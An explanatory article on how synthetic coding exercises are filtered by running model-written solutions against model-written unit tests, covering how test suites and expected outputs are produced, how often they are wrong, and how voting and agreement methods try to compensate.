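# Filtering synthetic coding exercises with model-written unit tests: what a pass guarantees and what it does not

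## How synthetic coding exercises are made and filtered

A synthetic coding exercise is a programming problem that a language model has written, normally with a solution that a model has also written. Companies and research groups produce thousands or millions of these exercises to train language models to write code. Because models make mistakes, developers often run each solution on a few small automatic checks, called unit tests, and keep only the exercises whose solution passes. In many projects a model writes the unit tests too. *Verification Limits Code LLM Training* (Gureja, Tommasone and colleagues, 2025) describes using models to write both the solutions and the tests as common practice. An exercise can therefore enter a training set without anyone reading the problem, the solution or the tests.

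### Why developers train on model-written exercises

A language model for code is first pretrained to predict the next piece of text, over trillions of pieces. The resulting base model can continue a half-finished program but follows plain-language requests less well. Developers therefore train it further on a much smaller set of requests paired with good responses, adjusting the model's internal numbers to make those responses more probable. This stage is called supervised fine-tuning, or usually instruction tuning when the requests are instructions.

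People can write the pairs, but this is expensive, especially for code, because the annotators have to be professional developers (Rozière, Gehring and colleagues, 2023, *Code Llama*). Meta's Llama 3 used 10 million human-annotated examples, according to *SelfCodeAlign* (Wei, Cassano and colleagues, 2024). The survey *Mastering the Craft of Data Synthesis for CodeLLMs* (Chen, Arthur and colleagues, 2024) lists three further drawbacks of human data: it contains the errors of programmers of very different skill, it can leak personal or company information, and it is scarce for little-used programming languages. A model developer can also copy the answers of a stronger commercial model, but the terms of service may forbid that, and a stronger model may not be available.

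Generating exercises takes relatively little computing time. In one run, Wei and colleagues produced about 16,000 finished exercises in seven hours on four graphics processors, and fine-tuning on them took another half hour.

The teacher model writes the problems, solutions or tests, and the student model trains on the result. They can be the same model. A sample is one problem statement paired with one solution.

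A unit test is one input together with the output that the solution must return for it, the expected output. Take the task "return the second-largest distinct value in a list, or None if there is none". A test suite for it, meaning all the unit tests attached to the problem, could consist of three lines of Python:

```python
assert second_largest([1, 2, 3]) == 2
assert second_largest([10, 4]) == 4
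assert second_largest([-1, -5, -3]) == -3
```

Each line calls the function and stops with an error if the returned value differs from the number on the right. Checking whether a solution passes means running it, and unknown code may delete files or never finish. Developers therefore run it in a sandbox, a closed-off environment that keeps the code from reaching the rest of the machine. Wei and colleagues built theirs with the container software Docker and installed common Python packages, such as NumPy and PyTorch, so that solutions using them would work.

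### One pipeline from start to end

Chen, Arthur and colleagues divide making such data into four steps: collecting seed material, generating new samples from it, filtering them, and evaluating the result. SelfCodeAlign is a convenient example of these steps because its makers published nearly every detail. Its models are now old. The main run used CodeQwen1.5-7B, a base model with about 7 billion parameters, as both teacher and student.

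Wei and colleagues began with The Stack V1, a large collection of permissively licensed code, and extracted 5,359,051 Python functions that have a docstring, the short description a programmer writes at the top of a function. They then removed functions that failed an automatic type check, resembled benchmark problems, nearly duplicated other functions, or had a poor docstring, as judged by another model, StarCoder2-15B. They also removed every function that returns no value, because the later tests would need a returned value to compare with the expected output. This left 248,934 functions, fewer than 5 percent of the original set, to serve as the seeds.

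The base model first lists the programming concepts that occur in a seed. In one published example, the seed is a two-line function that extracts the domain from an email address, and the model lists "domain extraction from email addresses", "URL manipulation" and "string manipulation". The model then writes a new task from these concepts, not from the seed itself, using a randomly drawn difficulty (easy, medium or hard) and a category (function, class or whole program). In the email example, the new task asks for a class that extracts domains, splits web addresses into their parts, searches text for a pattern and checks whether an address is valid and can open in a browser. When Wei and colleagues had the model write tasks directly from the seeds instead, the student was weaker.

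For each task, the model next samples several outputs, each a pair (*response*, *tests*) in Wei and colleagues' notation. The tests follow the response they check, so the model writes each test suite with its own program already in context. The suites vary in thoroughness. The one for the email class covers four methods but omits a fifth, which opens a browser window, with a comment that Python cannot test it.

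The sandbox then runs every response on its tests. Wei and colleagues discarded the responses that failed. If several responses to a task passed, they picked one at random for the training set. In a smaller run with 37,000 seeds, a randomly chosen response passed its own tests about 24 percent of the time, and about 15,600 of roughly 27,700 tasks had at least one passing response. The passing responses also made better training data than the failing ones. The full run yielded 74,000 task-response pairs.

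Wei and colleagues prepared 21 worked examples to show the model what a concept list, a task, a response and a set of tests should look like. Nobody independently solved the 74,000 tasks, and they list the possibility that some tests are wrong among the method's limitations.

### The filter as a rule

The execution filter is the step that runs each solution on its test suite and keeps or drops the sample. Gureja and colleagues state it formally. Let *p* be a problem, *s* a solution and *T* the test suite for *p*. Define

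V(s; T) = (number of tests in T that s passes) / (number of tests in T)

and keep the pair (p, s) if

V(s; T) ≥ τ

where τ, the pass threshold, is a number between 0 and 1. It is usually 1, so a single failed test is enough to drop a sample. With ten tests and τ = 0.7, a solution could fail three of them and stay.

The calculation uses only the program and the tests, so the problem statement *p* affects the result only as far as the tests reflect it.

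Pipelines differ in how they assign tests and how many passing solutions they keep. Gureja and colleagues use one test suite per problem and keep every solution that reaches the pass threshold. In SelfCodeAlign, each response includes its own test suite, and the pipeline keeps one passing response per task.

Now consider two solutions to the second-largest-value task.

```python
# Program A
def second_largest(xs):
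    return sorted(xs)[-2]

# Program B
def second_largest(xs):
    distinct = sorted(set(xs))
    return distinct[-2] if len(distinct) > 1 else None
```

Program A sorts the list and returns the second item from the end. Program B removes duplicates before it sorts, and returns None when fewer than two distinct values remain. On the input [-1, -5, -3], both programs sort the values into [-5, -3, -1] and return -3, as the test requires. Both also return 2 and 4 for the other two inputs. V is therefore 3/3 for each program, and the filter keeps both at any threshold, even though only Program B is correct.

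A filter of this kind has four possible outcomes:

| | Filter keeps the sample | Filter drops the sample |
|---|---|---|
| **Solution is correct** | Right decision (Program B) | False reject |
| **Solution is wrong** | False accept (Program A) | Right decision |

The sandbox records every pass and failure, so a developer knows the column totals. Filling in the rows requires an independent way to tell correct solutions from wrong ones, such as a reference solution that a competent person has checked. Newly invented problems usually don't come with one.

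Real samples can be hard to place in the table, even by hand. Wei and colleagues print one example in which the task is to count the non-overlapping occurrences of one string in another. The task statement incorrectly gives the count of "aba" in "abababa" as three, which is right only if overlaps count; without overlaps, there are two. The response counts overlaps and returns 3, which matches the test, so the sample passes. This is a false accept under the written requirement, although the program's output matches the count given in the task statement.

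### Benchmarks for the student model

Since developers cannot easily inspect the rows of the table, they often judge a filter by its effect: they fine-tune a student on the filtered data and give it a benchmark, a fixed set of problems with trusted tests. The usual score is pass@1, the share of problems that the model solves with a single attempt. It belongs to a family of scores, pass@k, which give the probability that at least one of *k* attempts succeeds. If a model makes *n* attempts at a problem and *c* of them pass, the estimate for that problem is

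pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose *b* items out of *a*. The fraction is the chance that all *k* chosen attempts are failures. For k = 1 the formula reduces to c/n, and the benchmark score is the average over all problems.

These benchmarks recur in the literature on the filter:

- HumanEval consists of 164 hand-written Python problems with 7.7 tests each on average. Its makers wrote the problems by hand, as they explain in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021), because their models had already trained on much of the public code on GitHub, which includes solutions to many existing problems.
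- MBPP is a collection of short crowd-sourced Python problems. Its cleaned-up version has 427 problems with about three tests each.
- HumanEval+ and MBPP+ add far more tests to the same kinds of problem, about 80 times and 35 times as many respectively. *Is Your Code Generated by ChatGPT Really Correct?* (2023) introduced HumanEval+, and its larger suites exposed a considerable amount of wrong code that the original tests had missed.
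- LiveCodeBench gathers recent problems from competitive programming sites such as LeetCode and Codeforces, so that a model is less likely to have seen them in training. It grows over time: the version that Wei and colleagues used had 400 problems, and later ones have more.

Yandex's *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026) reports that HumanEval and MBPP are approaching saturation even for good base models, before any fine-tuning. Researchers still use them. *Compound Prompt Constraints in LLM Code Generation* (2026), for example, uses HumanEval+ for all its measurements. Most of the published experiments on the filter used small models, which still had room to improve on these benchmarks.

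### From choosing answers to building datasets

Researchers first used model-written tests to choose among a model's answers at inference time. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2022) report in *CodeT* that one version of Codex, OpenAI's code model at the time, solved 33.5 percent of HumanEval problems with a single attempt, but produced at least one correct program in a hundred attempts for 77.4 percent. Because nobody had a way to pick out the correct program, CodeT had the same model write both the solutions and the tests, ran every solution on every test, and chose an answer from the pattern of agreement. With the strongest Codex version, this raised pass@1 on HumanEval from 47.0 to 65.8 percent. CodeT used this method only to select answers, not to build training data. It remains a standard point of comparison for answer-selection methods, as in *Inference-Time Code Selection via Symbolic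 Equivalence Partitioning* (2026).

A year later, Meta used the idea to make training data. Rozière and colleagues prompted Llama 2 70B for 62,000 interview-style questions, and about 52,000 remained after they removed exact duplicates. For each question, Code Llama 7B wrote unit tests and ten solutions, and the first solution to pass the tests went into the dataset. They chose the 7B model because, for the same computing budget, many attempts from it worked better than fewer attempts from the 34B version. This produced about 14,000 triplets of question, tests and solution, so the procedure found a passing solution for just over a quarter of the questions.

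*OpenCodeInstruct* (Ahmad, Ficek and colleagues, 2025) released 5 million samples, while the public instruction sets it lists for comparison range from 20,000 to 435,000. The NVIDIA team collected some of the seed functions using SelfCodeAlign's procedure. One model, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, wrote the solutions and then ten unit tests for each. The team did not apply the filter before release but stored each solution's pass rate next to it, so whoever trains on the data can choose τ.

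The Alice AI team's 2026 report describes a synthetic corpus of hard competitive-programming problems. A model invented some of them from ideas in computer science papers and others from a list of 1,000 algorithms, and it made harder ones by combining two existing problems. For each problem, the team generated detailed reasoning, a Python solution and tests, then filtered by execution to remove code that did not run, incorrect tests, and problem statements that contradicted their own examples. Unlike SelfCodeAlign, the team used the data for pretraining, including a late stage devoted to reasoning, rather than for supervised fine-tuning. Also unlike SelfCodeAlign, they checked the generated tests against solutions they knew to be correct, which a developer can do only where such solutions exist.

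## How a teacher model writes tests

A model that writes a unit test chooses an input and writes the output that a correct solution would return. It can get either one wrong. In the second-largest-value task, the input [5, 5, 3] separates the wrong Program A, which returns 5, from the correct Program B, which returns 3. The three-line suite given earlier has no list with a repeated maximum, so it does not detect this difference. If a model chose [5, 5, 3] but wrote 5 as the expected output, Program A would pass the test and Program B would fail it.

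Some pipelines therefore have the model write only the test inputs and get the expected outputs from elsewhere, such as a trusted solution or a vote among several candidate solutions.

### The form of a test

A test for a function-writing task is usually an assertion like those shown earlier. Gureja and colleagues have their teacher model use each language's customary tool: unittest in Python, JUnit in Java, cassert in C++ and console.assert in JavaScript.

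Competition problems more often call for a whole program that reads text and prints text, so a test is an input text paired with the expected output. Ruan, Jiang and colleagues (2026) point out in *EvolveCoder* that existing collections often pack several examples into one pair, hiding which ones a program got wrong. They had GPT-4.1-mini turn each problem into a harder one with a function signature and about 20 separate assertions. Separate assertions also suit the execution filter, which counts tests one by one.

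A test can't rely on a single expected output when a task has several right answers, such as "print any shortest route". Contest organisers handle these tasks with a checker, a small program that checks whether an output is acceptable. In *AutoCode*, Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2025) have a model write three checkers for each problem. They run the checkers on 40 model-written cases with known verdicts and keep the one that gives the correct verdict most often.

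### Assertions written straight from a prompt

The simplest method is to give the model the problem and ask for tests. Gureja and colleagues use a "minimal" prompt that contains only the problem statement and a request for at least three different tests, at least two of them with nontrivial inputs.

For OpenCodeInstruct, Ahmad and colleagues also gave the model its own solution and warned that it might be wrong. The model had to write ten assertions, each a complete line that runs without a testing library, and put each one between tags so that a script could extract it.

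Their prompt also contains a worked example, a function that returns the first repeated character in a string, or None if no character repeats. Two of its five sample assertions compare the result with "None" in quotation marks. In Python the string "None" does not equal the value None, so the correct solution printed just above would fail both. A model that copied this mistake would write tests that reject correct solutions wherever the right answer is None.

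When the model writes tests directly, it has to spell out every input in full, so the inputs stay small, and a program that is far too slow can pass. The model may also break the problem's rules, for example by supplying a zero where the input must be positive.

A teacher model also writes redundant tests. In *MIST-RL*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026) asked CodeRM-8B, a model trained specifically to write tests, for 20 tests on each HumanEval+ problem. They planted small faults in correct programs, such as a minus sign in place of a plus, and counted how many of the faulty copies, called mutants, the tests exposed. The most productive quarter of the tests, typically the first five, accounted for over 85 percent of the mutants exposed. About 60 percent of the later assertions checked logic that earlier ones had already covered.

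### Programs that generate the inputs

Instead of writing inputs, a model can write a program that produces them. For the second-largest-value task, such a generator could look like this:

```python
import itertools, random

def make_inputs(seed=42):
    for n in range(4):                       # lists of 0, 1, 2 and 3 items
        for xs in itertools.product([0, 1, 2], repeat=n):
            yield list(xs)
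    rng = random.Random(seed)
    for _ in range(5):                       # five long random lists
        yield [rng.randint(-10**9, 10**9) for _ in range(100_000)]
```

The first loop goes through all 40 lists of up to three items drawn from 0, 1 and 2. Program A crashes or returns a wrong value on 19 of them. It would nearly always pass the long random lists, because they almost never contain their maximum twice. Those lists test for a different fault, such as a method that takes hours on 100,000 numbers.

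The generator produces no expected outputs, so this method works only where something else can supply them.

In *Coder*, Wu, Li and colleagues (2026) compared direct prompting with generator programs for producing test inputs while building the training data for their X-Coder models. For direct prompting, they asked the model for 15 inputs, including edge cases and small, medium and large ones. For the generator, they gave the model the documentation of CYaRon, a Python library that makes random graphs, trees, polygons and other contest data, and asked it to write one program that saves input files of at least five kinds. A fixed random seed makes the files reproducible.

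Both methods were tested on problems from CodeContests, a collection of competition problems with known correct solutions. The correct solutions passed 77.4 percent of the directly prompted tests and 87.9 percent of the tool-generated ones. The tool-based method also produced more tests per problem, an average of 18.3 compared with 13.6, but used more compute.

A correct solution should pass every test, so the failures show faults in the tests. Both prompts request only inputs, and the X-Coder pipeline sets the expected outputs by vote, so the percentages probably include both inputs that break the problem's rules and wrong outputs chosen by vote. Even with generators, roughly one test in eight failed a correct solution, which is a high rate for a filter that requires solutions to pass every test. Wu and colleagues limit the comparison to their own pipeline.

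Zhou and colleagues use three generators for each problem. The first lists small inputs exhaustively. The second makes large random and extreme inputs, including numbers big enough to overflow and cases designed to make common shortcuts fail. The third builds inputs on which slow algorithms exceed the time limit.

Another program, the validator, then rejects inputs that violate the problem statement. This protects correct solutions, which may crash or print nonsense on such inputs. The model writes 10 valid inputs and 30 that are only slightly invalid, then three candidate validators. The candidate that correctly classifies the most inputs as valid or invalid becomes the validator.

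Test suites can differ greatly in quality even when they all come from generator programs. AutoCode tested its suites on 7,538 existing problems with about 196,000 human submissions, half of them correct. The suites accepted 3.7 percent of the wrong submissions and rejected 14.1 percent of the correct ones. Those of HardTests, an earlier dataset that also uses generator programs, accepted 12.1 percent of the wrong submissions and rejected 25.8 percent of the correct ones.

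However, tests from the three generators catch many of the same wrong submissions. On a second set of 720 recent problems, the full system accepted 1.3 percent of wrong submissions, and removing any one generator raised this to at most 1.7 percent. In these experiments, a reference solution supplied the expected outputs. A newly invented exercise has no reference solution, so its test suite would also contain any errors made by whatever supplies the outputs instead.

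### Showing the model a solution and the existing tests

Generators suit problems whose inputs follow stated rules. Other methods keep the assertions and give the model more context. In Gureja and colleagues' "structured" prompt, the model sees the problem, one candidate solution and the test suite from the minimal prompt. It must write at least four tests that differ from the existing ones, target more edge cases and exercise different parts of the code. It should aim for eight tests in total and pay attention to error handling.

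Seeing the old suite should help the model avoid repeating tests, and seeing the code can suggest where a fault might be. But the model may then copy the solution's behaviour, including its mistakes, into the expected outputs. The request for error handling can also lead the model to test behaviour the task does not specify. For example, the second-largest-value task does not say what should happen if the argument is a string, so a test that checks for a particular error message would reject solutions that meet every written requirement.

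A developer can measure whether a test suite exercises different parts of the code. A branch is one of the paths a program can take at a decision point, such as an "if", and branch coverage is the share of branches that the tests take. KodCode, a synthetic dataset that Xu, Liu and colleagues released in 2025, has a branch-coverage requirement for its tests. GPT-4o wrote both its solutions and its tests, according to Ruan and colleagues.

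A coverage requirement forces the model to write an input for every case that the solution handles. To cover Program B, the suite must include a list with fewer than two distinct values, because only such a list runs the path that returns None. Program A has no branches, so the single input [1, 2, 3] covers it completely. Its fault is a case that it fails to handle, and coverage measures only existing code, so full coverage doesn't require a test for that case. A test can also run a line without checking what the line computes, which is why Zhu and colleagues prefer to count exposed mutants.

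### Showing several candidate solutions

When several solutions to one problem disagree, at least one of them is wrong, and an input on which they disagree makes a useful test. Gureja and colleagues' "contrastive" prompt applies this idea by giving the model the problem and several candidate solutions and having it write five to eight tests meant to make candidates fail. The tests must cover rare inputs, every category of output (both answers for a yes-or-no problem), invalid input types, and inputs large enough that a correct but slow program fails.

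The paper's central rule for writing tests differs between the main text, where every test must fail at least one solution, and the printed prompt, where every solution must fail at least one test. If one of the solutions is correct, the model can follow the prompt's version only by writing a test with a wrong expected output. If every solution did fail a test, a filter with τ = 1 would drop them all.

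Gureja and colleagues then measured how the three prompts affect the trained model. DeepSeek-V3 wrote the problems, solutions and tests. For each prompt, they filtered the solutions at τ = 1, took 70,000 samples that passed, and added 70,000 existing competition samples and a small share of non-code data. They fine-tuned Cohere's Command 7B base model on each mixture three times with different random seeds, and averaged pass@1 over six benchmarks.

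| Prompt | What the model sees | Number of tests requested | Average pass@1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimal | The problem | At least 3 | Starting point |
| Structured | The problem, one solution, the minimal suite | About 8 | About 3 points higher |
| Contrastive | The problem, several solutions | 5 to 8 | About 1 point higher still |

The contrastive student scored 7 points above the base model, so more than half of the total gain came from changing the test prompt, with the amount of training data held constant.

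It is less clear that harder tests were the cause. The structured and contrastive suites also contain more tests than the minimal ones. However, in a separate experiment by the same team, using more than two tests per problem lowered the scores, which is evidence against quantity as the explanation. Each filter's 70,000 samples also come from whatever passed it, so the students may have learned from a different mix of problems as well as from more reliable solutions.

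To check whether the suites had become harder, the team had another Cohere model compare them on 100 problems. It picked the structured suite over the minimal one 92 times, and the contrastive suite over the structured one 64 times. The model judged how challenging the suites looked, so the comparison doesn't show whether their expected outputs were right.

Gureja and colleagues also tried using three models to write tests instead of one, while keeping the number and difficulty of the tests the same. Scores rose by 3 points in C++ and 1 point in Java, fell by 1 point in Python and hardly changed in JavaScript. This result gives no reason to add test writers for Python, the language of most synthetic exercises described so far.

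### Starting from programs that are wrong

Contrastive prompting depends on the candidates happening to contain useful mistakes. Several methods from 2026 produce or select the mistakes deliberately. They come from reinforcement learning, where a model attempts problems and receives a score, the reward, for each attempt. They were not designed to filter fine-tuning data, but their way of writing tests would also work for that.

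In *Robust Code RL via Faulty-Code-Driven Test case Synthesis and Dense Reward Shaping*, Zhang, Yan and colleagues (2026) first ask a model to write programs with subtle faults, such as a missed boundary or a loop that stops one step early. The pipeline runs each program on an existing test suite and keeps it only if it passes some tests and fails others. If several programs pass and fail the same tests, the pipeline keeps only one of them.

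The model then receives the problem, a reference solution and a batch of faulty programs, and writes tests that the reference should pass and the faulty programs should fail. A validator removes illegal inputs. The pipeline replaces each expected output with the reference solution's actual output and discards tests that every faulty program passes. It groups the remaining tests by which faulty programs fail them and draws from each group in turn, to avoid selecting 40 versions of the same test.

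One example is a problem about a tree, a network without loops. The input lists the connections and the sum of each point's distances to all the others. The program must work out the length of every connection. The problem came with 177 tests, and twelve faulty programs led to 75 more. Four tests were deleted from the combined set, and the pipeline picked 40 of the remaining 248.

The validator for this problem checks that the network is connected, has no loops and uses numbers in the permitted range, but not that the sums are possible. One accepted test describes a chain of eight points whose sums would make the first connection two-thirds of a unit long, although the problem allows only whole numbers. For this test, the reference solution prints 0, which is also outside the permitted range, so the test rejects correct programs that print something else.

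Zhang and colleagues found that invalid tests were common. Across about 3,300 problems with roughly 200 raw tests each, the validators rejected around 30 percent of the tests, and about 10 percent of the accepted ones were still invalid on manual inspection.

The tests nevertheless improved training. Qwen3-32B scored 65.4 percent on LiveCodeBench after reinforcement learning with tests from an existing dataset, CodeContests+. Adding the faulty-program tests raised this to 66.8, and selecting varied tests as well raised it to 67.8. However, the method needs a trusted reference solution, both to set the expected outputs and to show the model correct behaviour, so it cannot be used in this form for synthetic exercises that lack one.

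Ruan and colleagues do without a reference solution when they refine their tests. For each rewritten problem, eight models produce eight solutions each. The pipeline runs all 64 on the current suite and records every pass and failure in a table. It then requests new tests in two ways:

- In the adversarial prompt, the model sees the two solutions with the highest pass rates and three that disagree strongly with one another. It writes 20 tests intended to break at least one of the best solutions.
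- In the discriminative prompt, it sees five solutions with nearly identical results. It writes 20 tests, each of which at least one of the five must pass and at least one must fail.

In both cases, the model also sees the current tests and results. It must take the expected outputs from the problem statement, regardless of what the programs return. More of the discriminative tests survived the later filtering because fewer were duplicates.

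After three rounds, the average suite had grown from 10.8 to 35.0 tests, and the candidates' pass@1 had fallen from 43.80 to 31.22 percent. Wrong expected outputs could cause such a drop, as could better test inputs. Ruan and colleagues instead cite training results, in which a 4-billion-parameter model averaged 49.0 percent on four benchmarks after training with the final suites, compared with 46.6 percent with the initial ones. They do not guarantee that the tests are correct.

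The main protection against wrong tests is to delete any test that fewer than 10 percent of the candidates pass. With 64 candidates, that means any test that six or fewer pass. This rule will remove many tests with wrong expected outputs, but it will also remove correct tests on points that only a few candidates get right, which are the tests the method is meant to find.

Zhu and colleagues train a model to write tests for a given program one at a time. The model receives a reward for a test only if the test exposes a mutant that all its earlier tests missed. Otherwise it receives a penalty, which grows as the suite gets longer. In one example, a function checks whether rotating a list can sort it, and the mutant's loop skips rotation by exactly one position. CodeRM-8B wrote the test [3, 4, 5, 1, 2], which needs a larger rotation and so misses the fault. Zhu and colleagues' model wrote [2,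 1], which exposes it.

On HumanEval+, the trained model's test suites exposed 74.0 percent of the mutants with an average of 6.1 tests, while CodeRM-8B's exposed 45.5 percent with 7.6. The tests' correctness improved much less. The benchmark's own solutions passed the trained model's tests 74.9 percent of the time and CodeRM-8B's 70.6 percent of the time, so the trained model's tests still failed a correct program about a quarter of the time.

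Mutants are also limited by the program they come from, which in a synthetic exercise is the unchecked solution. Changing the index −2 in Program A to −1, −3 or 2 gives three mutants. The suite would catch all three with the input [1, 2, 3], but Program A would still pass.

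## Where expected outputs come from and how often they are wrong

A newly invented exercise has no trusted solution to run, so a model must also supply the expected outputs, either by writing them directly or by writing programs that compute them. Some of these outputs will be wrong, and the execution filter cannot detect these errors.

### What a wrong answer key does

A wrong answer key is an expected output that contradicts the problem statement. Suppose a model adds this test to the three-line suite for the second-largest-value task:

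```python
assert second_largest([5, 5, 3]) == 5    # wrong: the answer is 3
```

Program A now passes all four tests, and Program B, which correctly returns 3, passes three. At the usual pass threshold of τ = 1, the filter keeps the wrong program and drops the correct one, so one wrong expected output causes both a false accept and a false reject. Lowering τ to 0.75 would keep both programs, but Program A would still have the higher score.

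If the model had written 7 instead of 5, both programs would have failed. A random slip like this makes the developer discard a correct sample but does not let a wrong one in. A shared error is more dangerous, where the test and the solution contain the same mistake, or several candidate solutions do. A developer therefore needs to know both how often a source of expected outputs is wrong and how often its mistakes match those in the solutions. Most published measurements cover only how often the source is wrong.

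### Answers that one model states

When a model writes an expected output directly, it has to predict the result without running any code. Finding the second-largest of three numbers this way is easy, but finding the shortest route through a large network is hard.

In *rStar-Coder* (2025), a team led by Microsoft Research Asia had GPT-4o write test inputs together with their expected outputs for 64 contest problems that had trusted solutions. Only 12.7 percent of the outputs were right. GPT-4o is an old model, and contest problems are a hard case for this method.

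The method does better on less specialised programming tasks. In *Consistency Meets Verification*, Taherkhani, DaghighFarsoodeh and colleagues (2026) had three models write tests for two benchmarks, BigCodeBench-Hard and LBPP, and counted a test as valid if the benchmark's own solution passed it. When a model wrote each test in one go, 35 to 70 percent were valid, depending on the model and benchmark.

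The team then had the model write each test in two steps. The model first wrote the test without its expected output, then filled in the output several times, and the pipeline kept the most frequent answer. This raised the share of valid tests to between 51 and 77 percent. About half of the improvement came from separating the two steps, without generating the output more than once.

Two graduate students sorted 100 of the invalid tests by cause, and a third settled their disagreements:

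| Cause | Share of invalid tests |
|---|---|
| Expects behaviour that the specification does not request | 28% |
| Calls the wrong function or library interface | 19% |
| Misunderstands what the function should do | 15% |
| Misreads an edge case | 12% |
| The specification is ambiguous or incomplete | 12% |
| Input breaks the stated rules | 7% |
| Output has the wrong format | 7% |

In the largest group, for example, a test might require a function to sort a list in place when the specification only requires it to return a sorted list. Such a test rejects correct solutions even though it does not contradict the specification.

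Newer models make far fewer of these mistakes when the specification is precise. In *Who Verifies the Builder?* (Sion and April, 2026), Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-5.5 wrote tests for three small services, each with ten written requirements. Only 0.7 to 2.3 percent of these tests had a wrong expected result. The first count was 7 to 11 percent because the software that ran the tests called every test function without arguments. This bug accounted for 282 of the 323 tests that had seemed invalid, and it was found only because the model that had written the programs rejected the reported failures.

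Even if only 2 percent of expected outputs were wrong, independently of one another, about 18 percent of ten-test suites would contain at least one wrong expected output. At τ = 1, a single wrong expected output is enough to drop a correct solution.

### Agreement between groups of solutions and tests

CodeT runs all of a model's solutions on all of the model's tests and assumes that any solution or test may be wrong. It groups solutions that pass exactly the same tests. A group scores higher the more solutions it contains and the more tests they pass, and CodeT takes its answer from the highest-scoring group.

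Taherkhani and colleagues use the same idea to sort tests, with this score:

score = (number of tests passed) × √(number of solutions in the group)

The square root keeps a large group of solutions from outscoring a small group that passes more tests. The pipeline takes one solution from the highest-scoring group as its reference and discards every test that this solution fails.

Suppose a model writes nine solutions to the second-largest-value task, some like Program A and some like Program B, and five tests. Both kinds of solution pass the two ordinary tests. Two others use the input [5, 5, 3], one with the correct expected output of 3 and the other with 5. The fifth uses the input [7], on which Program A crashes, and has the expected output None.

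| | Tests passed | Score if 3 solutions are like A and 6 like B | Score if 7 are like A and 2 like B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solutions like Program A | 3 | 3 × √3 ≈ 5.2 | 3 × √7 ≈ 7.9 |
| Solutions like Program B | 4 | 4 × √6 ≈ 9.8 | 4 × √2 ≈ 5.7 |

In the first case, the method picks the correct group and throws out the test with the wrong answer key. In the second, it picks the wrong group, even though that group passes fewer tests, so it keeps the wrong answer key and throws out the two tests that would have shown that Program A is wrong.

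The first outcome was much more common in Taherkhani and colleagues' experiments. This step kept 89 to 96 percent of the valid tests, but 9 to 16 percent of the tests that remained were still invalid.

The chosen solution passes all the remaining tests because the method deleted the ones it failed. Running the execution filter on that solution afterwards would add no evidence that it is correct.

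### Mutual verification in rStar-Coder

A model can also write only the test inputs and let programs compute the expected outputs. A voted label is an expected output chosen by taking the most common answer among several candidate solutions. For example, if six programs return 3 for the input [5, 5, 3], two return 5 and one crashes, the voted label is 3.

*rStar-Coder* uses a strict version of this vote. GPT-4o wrote about 1.57 million new contest-style problems, using 37,754 human-written ones as seeds. For each new problem, the reasoning model QwQ-32B wrote 16 solutions, and the pipeline ran them all on the same inputs, of which there were at least 50. Solutions counted as agreeing only if their outputs matched on every input. If enough solutions agreed, the pipeline accepted them and their outputs. Otherwise, it discarded the problem.

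Normally, at least 60 percent of the solutions, or ten of the 16, had to agree. For problems derived from harder Codeforces tasks, the team lowered the requirement to 40 percent, so seven matching solutions could determine the expected outputs even if the other nine disagreed. About 380,000 problems met the requirement, just under a quarter of those written. The team then kept the fastest accepted solution for each problem.

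Requiring agreement on the whole set of inputs is much stricter than voting on each input separately. Programs A and B return the same value whenever the list has at least two items and the maximum occurs once, so they would agree on most inputs. A single input on which they differ, such as [5, 5, 3], is enough to put them in different groups, but the set has to contain one.

To check the labels, the team ran the vote on 3,150 inputs from the 64 contest problems it had used for GPT-4o. The voted labels matched the trusted solutions' outputs 96.8 percent of the time. However, these problems were written by humans, and people had already used and solved them. Model-written statements are more likely to be ambiguous, so their voted labels could well be less accurate.

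### Voting, weighting and a held-out check in X-Coder

Wu and colleagues vote on each input separately and then choose the candidate solution that best matches the voted labels. They call this dual verification because it is meant to check both the tests and the solutions.

Let *x*ᵢ be the inputs and A₁ to Aₘ the candidate solutions, usually eight of them. The voted label for input *x*ᵢ is

ŷᵢ = argmax_y Σⱼ 1[Aⱼ(xᵢ) = y]

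The term 1[…] equals 1 if the statement in the brackets is true and 0 otherwise, so the sum counts the candidates that return *y*. "Argmax" picks the value of *y* with the highest count.

Each test then receives a weight *w*ᵢ. The pipeline sorts the tests by the size of their input file and divides them into four equal groups with weights of 1, 2, 3 and 4, so the largest inputs count most. It also splits the tests at random into two halves, G for choosing a solution and V for checking the choice. On the first half, each candidate gets the score

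Sⱼ = Σ_{i in G} wᵢ · 1[Aⱼ(xᵢ) = ŷᵢ]

and the candidate with the highest score becomes the provisional choice. On the second half, the pipeline compares the candidates' plain accuracy, without weights:

Accⱼ = (number of tests in V on which Aⱼ returns ŷᵢ) / (number of tests in V)

The published algorithm discards the task unless the provisional choice also has the highest accuracy on V. The paper's main text requires only a "competitively high" accuracy.

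The held-out half guards against a candidate that did well on the first half by luck. It offers little protection against shared errors, because its labels also come from the candidates' votes. If most candidates are based on the same misreading of the problem, the labels in both halves will reflect it.

Unlike the execution filter at τ = 1, this procedure selects the best candidate, which need not pass every test. The labels can even be entirely right when no candidate is, as with these three programs for the second-largest-value task:

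| Input | Program X | Program Y | Program Z | Voted label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| [5, 5, 3] | 3 | 3 | 5 | 3 |
| [7] | None | 7 | None | None |
| [-1, -5, -3] | 0 | -3 | -3 | -3 |

Each program has a different fault. Program X starts its running maximum at 0, Program Y returns the only value of a one-item list, and Program Z counts duplicates. Because only one program fails on each input, the vote gives the correct answer on every input. But all three programs are wrong, and a rule that selects the highest-scoring program would still pick one of them. An execution filter with the same labels and τ = 1 would reject all three.

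Wu and colleagues report that only 23.66 percent of the selected solutions passed all their voted tests, and that 30 percent passed fewer than 40 percent of them. These figures may be unreliable, because the paper also gives the same distribution for single attempts by DeepSeek-R1-0528, the model that wrote the solutions.

### How accurate X-Coder's labels and solutions are

Wu and colleagues first tested the procedure on TACO, a collection of contest problems with trusted answers. They took 500 tasks with 20 tests each, had DeepSeek-R1-0528 write 4, 8 or 16 solutions per task, and compared the results with the true outputs.

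| Candidate solutions per task | Correct voted labels | True tests passed by the selected solution, on average | Tasks whose selected solution passes every true test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 94.39% | 91.79% | 84.20% |
| 8 | 94.73% | 92.15% | 85.00% |
| 16 | 95.13% | 92.50% | 85.80% |

With eight candidates, the paper reports an error rate of 7.85 percent for the selected solutions, measured as the share of tests they fail. But 15 percent of the selected solutions failed at least one true test, which makes them wrong.

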